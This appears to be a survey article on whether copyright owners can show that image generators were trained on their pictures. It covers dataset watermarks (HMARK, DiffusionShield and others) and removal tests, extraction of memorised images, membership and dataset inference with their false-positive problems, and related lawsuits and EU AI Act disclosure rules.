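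The team fine-tuned a face generator on 10,000 marked pictures, then tested the decoder on 100 pictures from it and 100 from the original generator. With LoRA fine-tuning, the decoder classified 98.6% of the pictures correctly and recovered 95.1% of the bits of an 8-bit message. When the team fine-tuned the whole network, the decoder classified 98.1% correctly but recovered only 87.4% of the bits. Using 1,000 marked pictures instead of 10,000 made almost no difference to detection, and blurring, compressing or resizing the generated pictures made little difference.

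A fairer test for false positives uses a generator fine-tuned on the same pictures without the marks, since an innocent developer may well have trained on similar material. The decoder wrongly flagged 6.07% of this generator's pictures, about twice the rate for the original generator. Li, Ding and colleagues give error rates only for single pictures. Testing a hundred pictures should be much more reliable, because the decoder would flag about six from a model trained without the marks and nearly a hundred from one trained with them.

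The message gives some extra protection against mistakes, though it's hard to say how much. On unmarked pictures, the decoder got only 30% of the bits right, while random output would get half right. Its output therefore isn't random, and some 8-bit numbers may come up far more often than others, so the chance of it producing a particular owner's number by accident isn't simply 1 in 256. Longer messages would make accidents rarer and allow more owners, but the decoder recovered only 68.7% of the bits of a 32-bit message. An error-correcting code, which repeats information so that some bits can be wrong, raised recovery above 90%.

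HMARK is further from practical use than these figures suggest. The test generator draws only faces, takes no prompts and works on pixels. Li, Ding and colleagues say latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion may need additional training. The generator was trained only on marked pictures, so the results don't show what happens when marked pictures are a small part of the data. The mark can also make people look slightly older, which portrait photographers might not accept.

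### Other training methods and damaged marks

An owner can't choose how other people will train on her pictures. In *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (November 2025), Wang, Sun and colleagues compared DIAGNOSIS with three other schemes (DiffusionShield, WatermarkDM and SIREN) under the same conditions. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four methods, including LoRA and textual inversion, each with and without training the text encoder. Each run used ten pictures of celebrity faces, Pokémon or paintings.

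They also tested a method for removing marks, called DeAttack, which damages each picture with blur, noise or compression and then repairs it with an image-restoration network. This is much like the noisy upscaling that weakened Glaze. The table gives the range of detection scores for each scheme. The last three columns are for faces only, and the removal test used LoRA.

| Scheme | All methods and datasets | After blur, JPEG compression or noise | Before DeAttack | After DeAttack |
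|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionShield | 96–100% | 82–100% | 99% | 98–100% |
| WatermarkDM | 50–100% | 89–100% | 97% | 48–56% |
| DIAGNOSIS | 18–98% | 16–100% | 40% | 68–78% |
| SIREN | 52–58% | 50–54% | 55% | 52% |

DiffusionShield did best overall, although WatermarkDM usually scored higher on images with added noise. WatermarkDM worked on faces and Pokémon but often failed on paintings. SIREN was hardly better than guessing.

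When Wang, Sun and colleagues mixed marked faces with unmarked ones, DiffusionShield's scores stayed close to 100%. With 40% of the pictures marked, most of WatermarkDM's scores were between 78% and 98%, which contradicts their statement that it couldn't be traced in this test. The results for DIAGNOSIS varied so much that the effect of mixing is hard to see. With only ten pictures per run, much of this variation could be chance.

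The scores also don't all measure the same thing. DIAGNOSIS scores are all multiples of 2%, so they are probably the share of 50 generated pictures that the classifier flagged. If so, a model that wasn't trained on the marked images should score close to zero, and even the lowest result, 16%, would pass the 13.1% threshold if the classifier rarely flags unwarped pictures. WatermarkDM scores are mostly multiples of 1/64, so they are probably the share of correct bits in a 64-bit message, where guessing gives 50%. A DIAGNOSIS score of 40% may therefore be better evidence of training on marked images than a WatermarkDM score of 60%.

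More seriously, the main results include no scores for models trained on clean pictures, so readers can't tell how often each detector would lead to a false accusation against a developer. Even a score of 100% is weak evidence if the detector also finds the mark in pictures from a clean model.

This gap affects the removal test too. Wang, Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that their method can completely remove dataset watermarks. It did so for WatermarkDM, whose score fell from 97% to about 50%, but DiffusionShield's score hardly changed and DIAGNOSIS's rose. Perhaps the repair left distortions that the classifier misidentified as the warp, in which case the original mark might be gone and the 68% to 78% would be false positives. Scores for clean pictures treated the same way would settle the question. The test shows that a developer can remove one of the four marks, which is still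 a warning to owners who rely on a single scheme.

The evidence on WatermarkDM is also inconsistent between studies. Li, Ding and colleagues compared HMARK with a scheme they call Recipe, which appears to be WatermarkDM under another name. After fine-tuning, Recipe's detector did no better than chance. Both studies used celebrity faces but different generators, which may be enough to explain the conflicting results. A scheme that works on one kind of generator may therefore not work on another.

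Developers could also look for marks directly. The detector that Huang and colleagues built for CLIP's training data found most of the slightly warped pictures when they had false captions. Watermarked pictures have accurate captions, which should make them harder to find. If a developer finds and cleans the marked pictures before training, the owner loses her evidence.

### What a positive test proves

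A reliable positive test shows that information from the marked images reached the model. It doesn't show that the developer took them without permission, because the developer may have licensed them from an agency or trained on copies that somebody else posted. An owner can narrow down the source by giving each licensee a version with a different mark, which is one reason to use marks that carry many bits.

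A model may carry the mark even if its developer never used the owner's pictures. Sablayrolles and colleagues detected their mark in a classifier that had only learned to imitate another classifier trained on marked images. If generators behave similarly, a model trained on synthetic pictures from another company's generator could inherit the marks. Jang and colleagues saw this happen with planted logos. The owner would then need other evidence, such as download records, to find out who copied her work.

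A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the developer may have trained on too few of her pictures, removed the marks, or trained for too short a time. HMARK's decoder, for example, recovered less than 80% of the message before 2,000 steps of LoRA training.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Nearly all the evidence on generators comes from fine-tuning, where the owner's pictures make up a large part of a small dataset. This is the right test for cases where someone copies one artist's style from 20 pictures, but it provides little evidence about whether a mark would leave a trace in a base model trained on billions of pictures, of which one artist might have made 200. Those 200 would be about 0.00001% of LAION-5B's English pairs.

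Two of the experiments trained a model more fully. The radioactive marks worked in classifiers trained from scratch on 1.28 million pictures, but the lowest share of marked pictures tested was 1%, which would be 23 million pictures in LAION-5B's English part. A large photo agency might be able to mark nearly that many, but an artist couldn't. Wang, Chen and colleagues also ran what they call standard training on VQ Diffusion, another text-to-image model, with a dataset of 200 bird species. The classifier flagged 96% to 100% of the pictures from the marked models and 4% to 6% from the unmarked ones. The dataset was small and specialised, so this result doesn't show what would happen in web-scale training either.

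*EnTruth* (2025) also criticises existing watermarks, which need so many marked pictures that image quality suffers. It proposes making the model memorise a template instead.

The marked images' share of the whole dataset may matter less than their number, or than their share of the captions that use a particular word. Backdoors in CLIP depended more on the number of poisoned pairs than on their share, and Nightshade had to outweigh only the clean pairs about one word. If an artist's name appears in 250 captions and 200 of those are for her own marked pictures, the mark would dominate what the model learns about her name, however large the rest of the dataset is. The experiment with different bird species supports this on a small scale.

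The trace may also be weaker than expected. To learn a faint warp, a model may have to see a picture more times than it does when a developer trains a base model. Recaptioning can remove the artist's name, and later training on selected pictures and human preferences could reduce whatever trace the model has learned.

A useful first experiment would be to continue training a current generator on 100,000 image-caption pairs, including 200 marked pictures by one artist, and then test prompts with and without her name. Repeating this with the same 200 pictures among a million pairs would show whether the number of marked pictures or their share determines the result. Running the same test on models trained with unmarked copies of the pictures would give the false positive rate, which the 2025 comparison lacks.

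Even a mark that survived pretraining would protect only images published after the owner added it. Developers already have unmarked copies of almost everything that was online when they built their datasets, and a watermark added later can't show whether a model was trained on those copies.

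## Can it be shown that unmarked copyrighted images were used in training?

Copyright owners can sometimes show this, but rarely from the model alone. Most pictures in existing training sets carry no deliberate mark, so their owners have to look for traces that training left by accident. The most convincing trace is a near-copy generated by the model, but models produce these for only a tiny share of their training images. Statistical tests can be run on any picture, but their results are much easier to dispute.

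An owner should first check whether the developer named its sources. LAION published the web addresses of the images in LAION-5B, so for Stable Diffusion she can search that list for her pictures, which is more direct than any test. The tests matter most for models whose developers keep their training data secret.

### Getting the model to reproduce a picture

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, made Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce pictures from its training set. They expected it to memorise mainly pictures that were repeated many times in that set, so they used CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates among the 160 million images. They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images, 175 million in all.

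A generator normally draws a different picture each time it starts from new noise, so if it keeps drawing the same one, it has probably memorised it. The team's program therefore flagged a caption when at least 10 of the 500 pictures generated from it were nearly identical to each other. To keep plain backgrounds from making different pictures look alike, the program cut each picture into 16 tiles and compared two pictures by their least similar tiles.

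The team then compared the flagged pictures with the training images. They counted an image as extracted if

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2} \;\leq\; 0.15$$

where *a* and *b* are the two pictures, each with *d* colour values between 0 and 1. This is a strict rule. A new, perfectly recognisable picture of Barack Obama doesn't count, because it isn't close to any particular photo.

The team extracted 94 images by this rule. Checking the 1,000 most suspicious pictures by eye brought the total to 109, or about one for every 3,200 captions. One was the photo from Ann Graham Lotz's Wikipedia page, which the model reproduced almost exactly when given her name. About 35% of the extracted images came with a notice that restricted their use.

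Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in the training set. The team searched only for duplicated images, so the result can't show how often the model memorises others. But when they tried 10,000 unusual images, they extracted none. A stock photo that hundreds of shops have copied is therefore a much better candidate for extraction than a drawing on one artist's website.

Google's Imagen memorised more than Stable Diffusion. It reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images, though this isn't directly comparable with the Stable Diffusion result, which covered 350,000 captions. In a fairer comparison, the test on unusual images, Imagen reproduced three of 500, and each of the three had appeared only once in its training data.

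### What later extraction work found

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted images with far less computation, including from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. He also described "template verbatims", pictures that a model reproduces largely intact but with some part changed. Removing duplicates from the training set doesn't reliably prevent these, because deduplication software may miss copies that differ in one area.

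Newer models seem to copy less exactly. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 did not fully reproduce one template that version 1.4 had memorised, but still drew recognisable parts of it, such as a person in a specific pose. The researchers could match the distorted picture to its source because they already knew the template from the older model. An owner without that knowledge would find the match harder to make, and a court might not accept it.

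Most of these methods need captions or access to training data. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, describe one that needs neither. They add a lot of noise to a picture, let the model remove it, and repeat this thousands of times, starting each cycle from the last result. Most pictures keep changing, but the process can get stuck on a memorised one. In a run of 10,000 cycles on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it stayed on a picture of a room with a yellow chair for over 2,000 cycles.

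A reverse image search found almost the same room on the web, where shops paste different artworks onto its wall. The model had memorised the room but not the artworks, which changed from cycle to cycle. The method can show what a model has memorised, but an owner can't use it to check for a particular picture. It also requires control over the denoising process, which most commercial services don't offer.

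### Why a near-copy is good evidence

A near-copy is convincing because it's so unlikely to arise by chance. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, estimate the false positive rate for extraction as roughly

$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of prompts tried and $|\mathcal{U}|$ is the number of plausible outputs, assuming that these are about equally likely. They developed the argument mainly for text, but it also makes sense for pictures. A portrait can vary in pose, light, clothing and background, so a model that has never seen a particular portrait would almost never match all of these.

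For simple pictures, however, a close match doesn't prove copying. When Nasr and colleagues looked for matches among the tiny photos in CIFAR-10, nearly all the "copies" that passed an even stricter distance limit were blue skies or green landscapes, and many photos of the sky look alike.

Even a detailed copy, like a positive watermark test, doesn't show where the developer got the picture. A copyright owner can also make a model produce a copy by planting parts of her picture in other images. A model's failure to produce a copy is only weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the picture, because Stable Diffusion reproduced so few of the images it had trained on.

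### Testing a single picture

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given sample was in its training set. It doesn't require the model to draw a copy. Training reduces the model's error on the pictures it sees, so an unusually low error suggests that a picture was among them. For a picture *x* with latent *z* and caption *y*, the tester adds noise, asks the model to estimate it, and averages the error over *K* attempts:

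$$R(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_\theta(a_t z + b_t\varepsilon_k,\; t,\; c(y))\big\rVert^2$$

This is the loss used to train the generator, computed for one picture at one noise level *t*. The decision rule is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases}1 \;(\text{used in training}) & \text{if } R(x) < \tau\\ 0 \;(\text{not used}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The tester chooses the threshold τ so that only a small share of unused pictures, such as 1%, fall below it.

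The test works best at a moderate noise level, because with very little noise the model does well on any picture, and with too much it does badly on all of them. On CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues got the best results between steps 50 and 300 of 1,000. At step 100, their test identified 71% of the training pictures with a false positive rate of 1%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaging over several noise samples and mirrored copies of each picture raised the share of training pictures identified from 7% to 44%.

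These results came from a more elaborate rule than a single threshold. The team trained 16 models, each on a random half of the dataset, and used them to estimate the error to expect on each picture from models trained on it and from models that weren't. An outsider can't do this for a commercial generator, because they would have to train several similar models without knowing what data the generator was trained on.

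### Telling datasets apart instead

Small research models also make the task easier because they are trained on each picture hundreds of times. Large generators may be trained on each one only once or twice, which leaves a much weaker trace. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) introduces CopyMark, a benchmark for measuring how well the tests work in that case.

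Liang and You also corrected a problem in earlier tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had compared training pictures from LAION with unused pictures from MS-COCO, a separate photo collection. The two collections look different, so a test could succeed by recognising which collection a picture came from. Liang and You repeated the comparison with unused pictures also from LAION. As a check, they trained a "blind" classifier that used only the pictures, not Stable Diffusion.

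The table shows the share of training pictures that each method flagged, with its false positive rate in brackets. Each threshold came from a separate set of pictures, on which it gave a false positive rate of at most 1%.

| Method | Unused pictures from MS-COCO | Unused pictures from LAION |
|---|---|---|
| SecMI (loss) | 31.0% (0.8%) | 1.1% (0.9%) |
| PIA (loss) | 34.2% (1.1%) | 1.2% (0.9%) |
| PFAMI (loss) | 20.7% (0.7%) | 1.0% (1.1%) |
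| GSA₁ (classifier using the model's internal features) | 85.9% (9.7%) | 70.2% (27.0%) |
| Blind classifier | 90.0% (11.6%) | 45.9% (39.4%) |

With MS-COCO, the blind classifier did about as well as the best test without using any information from the model. With LAION, the three loss-based tests flagged pictures equally often whether or not they had been used in training. GSA₁ did better than the blind classifier, so the model's internal features may contain some information about its training data. But GSA₁ wrongly flagged 27% of the unused pictures, which is far too many to support an accusation.

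Tests can also be wrong about similar pictures. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag unused samples that closely resemble a training sample. They imagine an auditor presenting a positive result to a judge, and the accused company responding that the test also flags similar pictures the company never used. A photographer whose picture of a famous bridge is nearly identical to a thousand others would face this problem.

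Training on unmarked images is easier to show if someone fine-tuned a model on a few of an artist's pictures. *CGI-DM* (2024) reports an accuracy above 88% across several versions of Stable Diffusion. The method could help an artist whose style somebody has copied, but the result is weak evidence that training images can be detected in base models. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) warns that evaluating these tests on fine-tuned models can lead to false conclusions.

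### Combining weak signals

An owner usually has more than one picture, so dataset inference combines weak signals from many of them to test whether a developer trained on the collection. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method for image generators, Copyrighted Data Identification.

The owner needs two sets of pictures, the published ones she suspects the developer used and a reference set that the developer can't have used. Both must come from the same distribution, meaning that they differ no more than two random samples from one collection would. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) describes the procedure. The owner first computes several membership signals for each picture, such as the model's error at different noise levels. Using part of both sets, she trains a simple scoring model (logistic regression)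 to combine the signals into one number. Then she scores the remaining pictures and compares the averages with Welch's t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar{s}_P - \bar{s}_U}{\sqrt{v_P/n_P + v_U/n_U}}$$

Here *P* stands for the published pictures and *U* for the reference set. For each set, $\bar{s}$ is the average score, *v* the variance and *n* the number of pictures. If *t* is so large that chance would produce it less than 1% of the time, she concludes that the developer used her collection.

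Suppose that training raises the average score by 0.4 standard deviations. A test of one picture with a false positive rate of 1% would then catch only about 3% of the used pictures. With 70 pictures in each set, *t* would be about 2.4 on average, just above the cut-off, so the owner would detect the use about half the time. With 280 in each set, *t* would average 4.7 and she would almost always detect it. (These figures are an illustration, not results from an experiment.)

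Dubiński and colleagues report that as few as 70 pictures can be enough to identify their use in training with more than 99% confidence. That figure refers to the test's false positive rate, which is below 1% when a developer hasn't used the pictures, and not to the probability that the developer used them. The rate holds only if the reference set really is comparable.

The method also needs more access than most owners have. An owner needs the model's noise estimates to compute its error on her pictures, and a commercial service normally returns only finished images. She can test a model with public weights, but testing a closed one would require the company's cooperation or a court order. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) proposes a test that requires no knowledge of the model's internals and can examine either one picture or a set. The researchers evaluated it on pairs of pictures with closely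 matched content, a sensible way to reduce differences between used and unused pictures.

### Fine-tuning in two directions

D-Plus-Minus, from Man, Wei and Chen (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy*, changes the model and watches how it reacts. The tester collects three to six pictures of the same subject, such as one building, and makes two copies of the generator. She fine-tunes one copy towards the pictures and the other away from them. Both use the same loss, multiplied by *I*:

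$$L = I\cdot \mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert G(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t\varepsilon,\,p) - x\rVert^2\right]$$

*G* is the generator, *p* a prompt such as "a photo of [V] building", and $w_t$ a weight that depends on the noise level. Training makes the model better at restoring the picture *x* when *I* = 1 and worse when *I* = −1.

The tester then generates pictures with both copies and uses CLIP to measure how similar they are to the original model's pictures. She divides each similarity by the value for unrelated prompts, because fine-tuning changes those pictures too. The score is high if learning the subject changed the model little and unlearning it changed the model a lot, as one would expect if the original model had already learned the subject.

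Man and colleagues tested this method on 429 people, buildings and paintings. On average, it gave a subject used in training a higher score than an unused one 81% to 86% of the time, depending on which of four generators they tested. Results for single categories ranged from 70% for faces in SDXL to 95% for buildings in FLUX. The tester needs the model's weights, but not its training data or the original captions.

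These figures probably don't measure whether particular pictures were used. The used subjects mostly came from well-known datasets, and Man and colleagues checked them partly by prompting the models to draw them. The unused subjects came from recent uploads to social media and other sites, so the method may be detecting that a subject is famous or old. The labels are also uncertain for SDXL and FLUX, whose developers haven't disclosed their training data.

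The final score is also a problem as evidence because Man and colleagues rescale it using the lowest and highest results in the same category, so an artist's score depends on which other subjects the tester includes. They also call the subjects used in training "infringed", but a model can learn what a building looks like without anyone having infringed the copyright in a particular photo of it.

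### Can anyone know the false positive rate?

Liang and You showed that particular tests failed under fair conditions. Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that even a much better membership test couldn't prove that a company used someone's data. The owner has to show that her result would be unlikely if the company hadn't used the picture. For a picture *x* and a test result *T*, the false positive rate is

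$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f\sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[T(f,x)\in S\big]$$

where $D_0$ is the company's training set without the picture, *f* is a model trained on it, and *S* is the range of results that the owner counts as positive. To estimate this rate, she would have to train many models on $D_0$. She doesn't know what else is in the training set, and retraining a large generator even once is extremely expensive.

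Testing one finished model on many unused pictures doesn't measure the chance of a false positive for a particular picture. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain drawing happen to have a low error on it, while every model has a high error on all other unused pictures. A test that treats low error as evidence of training would have a 50% chance of a false positive for that drawing, but checking the test on the other pictures would show no false positives.

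Choosing comparison pictures is also difficult. Pictures published after the model was trained are certainly unused, but they may show newer phones, fashions or art styles. The owner could reduce these differences by comparing pictures from just before and just after data collection ended, but companies don't always state that date accurately, and they may have visited her website years earlier.

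She could also compare a published picture with her unpublished drafts, but finished pictures tend to be better than drafts, and publication leads other people to refer to the work. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A language model that wasn't trained on the books would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because so many other pages use the name. Similarly, an image generator could learn to draw a film character from fan art without training on any frame of the film.

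### Why random marks avoid the problem

The objection doesn't apply if the owner makes a random choice before publication. She could prepare 1,000 faint patterns, pick one at random, add it to her pictures and keep the other 999 secret. Later she measures how strongly the model responds to each pattern and ranks them. If the company didn't use her pictures, her choice had no influence on the model, so the chosen pattern is equally likely to end up anywhere in the ranking. Zhang and colleagues express this as

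$$\text{FPR} \leq \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible patterns and *k* is the lowest rank that she counts as a positive result. If she accepts only the top 10 of 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 1%. As with the secret directions in radioactive data, this holds for any model because the random choice is her own.

The mark must not influence other material on the web. A faint pattern that nobody notices meets this condition better than a new character that people start to draw.

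An owner could apply the same idea without adding a mark. Photographers often take two nearly identical shots, and a photographer could toss a coin to decide which to publish. If the company didn't use her photos, the model should favour the published shot in about half the pairs. With 200 pairs, it would favour the published shot in 117 or more by chance only about 1% of the time. Nobody appears to have tried this on an image generator. The published shots could still influence other pictures, and, like a watermark, the method can't help with pictures that are already online.

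### What defenders of dataset inference answer

Researchers who work on dataset inference accept part of the criticism. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of CDI's creators, write that owners rarely have a trustworthy reference set and agree that most tests of single pictures do little better than guessing under fair conditions. They propose generating the reference set instead.

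An image generator first redraws each of the owner's pictures, which gives similar pictures that the suspect model can't have trained on. Generated pictures contain small artefacts that could give them away, so the team also passes the owner's originals through the same generator's encoder and decoder, which adds similar artefacts to them. The method then treats the distribution of scores for the owner's pictures as a mixture:

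$$p_{\text{owner}}(s) = \pi\,p_{\text{used}}(s) + (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{unused}}(s)$$

The method uses the redrawn pictures to determine what scores to expect from pictures that were not used in training, then estimates the share of the owner's pictures that the developer used. For one image generator with 1.5 billion parameters, the estimates were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Testing 1,000 pictures took about 43 minutes on one graphics card.

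This is a practical improvement, but it doesn't fully answer Zhang and colleagues. All five models tested were trained on ImageNet, not on a web-scale collection. Łapacz and colleagues also left out the case where the developer used none of the pictures, because existing dataset inference methods already cover it. That case matters most to an innocent developer, and the experiments don't show how often the new method would give a misleadingly high estimate.

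They defend testing on ImageNet because its training and test pictures come from a random split, so a difference between the two groups must come from training. Zhang and colleagues agree that this is a fair way to evaluate a test in the laboratory, but they object to assuming that the same error rate holds for a commercial model with unknown training data.

Public descriptions can overstate what CDI shows. In CISPA's announcement, *A new method can detect whether copyright-protected images were used*, Koltermann (2025) writes that the technique can "prove" whether specific images were used. CISPA is the German research centre where some of CDI's creators work. CDI tests a collection, not specific images, and it gives good evidence only if the reference set is comparable. It could still help an owner decide whether to demand a company's training records.

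### What courts ask for

Liang and You doubt that membership tests would help much in court even if they worked. They point out that proving copying requires substantial similarity between the two works, so an owner needs generated pictures that resemble hers, and a test gives only a yes or no on whether her pictures were used in training. This objection applies mainly to claims about a model's output. A claim that the company copied pictures to build its training set depends directly on whether it used them.

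Łapacz and colleagues argue that US courts also need to know how much a company used, because fair-use analysis considers the "amount and substantiality of the portion used". But the law compares that portion with the copyrighted work, so a company that copies one whole photo has used all of that work, even if it copied none of the photographer's other photos.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty alleged that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on more than 12 million of Getty's pictures without permission, as Zhu and colleagues note. Some generated pictures contained distorted versions of Getty's visible watermark, which is strong evidence that Stability AI trained the model on pictures with that watermark, though it doesn't show which ones. Stability AI admitted that at least some of Getty's pictures were in the training data, so Getty didn't need a statistical test to prove this.

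During the London trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. That November, the High Court rejected the remaining copyright claim, finding that the model doesn't store copies of the pictures. It ruled that some generated watermarks infringed Getty's trade marks, but described this finding as very limited. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on the copyright question.

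In *Andersen v Stability AI*, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued several companies in California. In August 2024, the judge let their main copyright claims go ahead because they were plausible, without deciding whether the artists had proved them. His decision mentioned that the artists had cited academic work on models reproducing training images, so this research has had some influence in court.

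Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters. Man and colleagues mention *The Simpsons*, *The Avengers* and *Toy Story* among the works involved. A new picture of Homer Simpson wouldn't count as extracted under Nasr and colleagues' rule, because it needn't match any particular frame. The studios claim copyright in the characters themselves, so their argument doesn't depend on such a match.

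By the end of 2025, the courts had not ruled in either of the two American cases on whether the companies had infringed copyright, though they may have done so since. No ruling against an image generator appears to have relied on membership or dataset inference.

### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's guidelines, these models can include large image generators. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce it from August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

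Developers filling in the Commission's template are asked to name the main public datasets they used and to list the most heavily scraped web domains, generally the top 10% by amount of content. They aren't asked to list individual works. A large photo agency may therefore find its website in a summary, while an artist with a small site probably won't. The agency would still need the developer's records to find out which pictures the developer had used.
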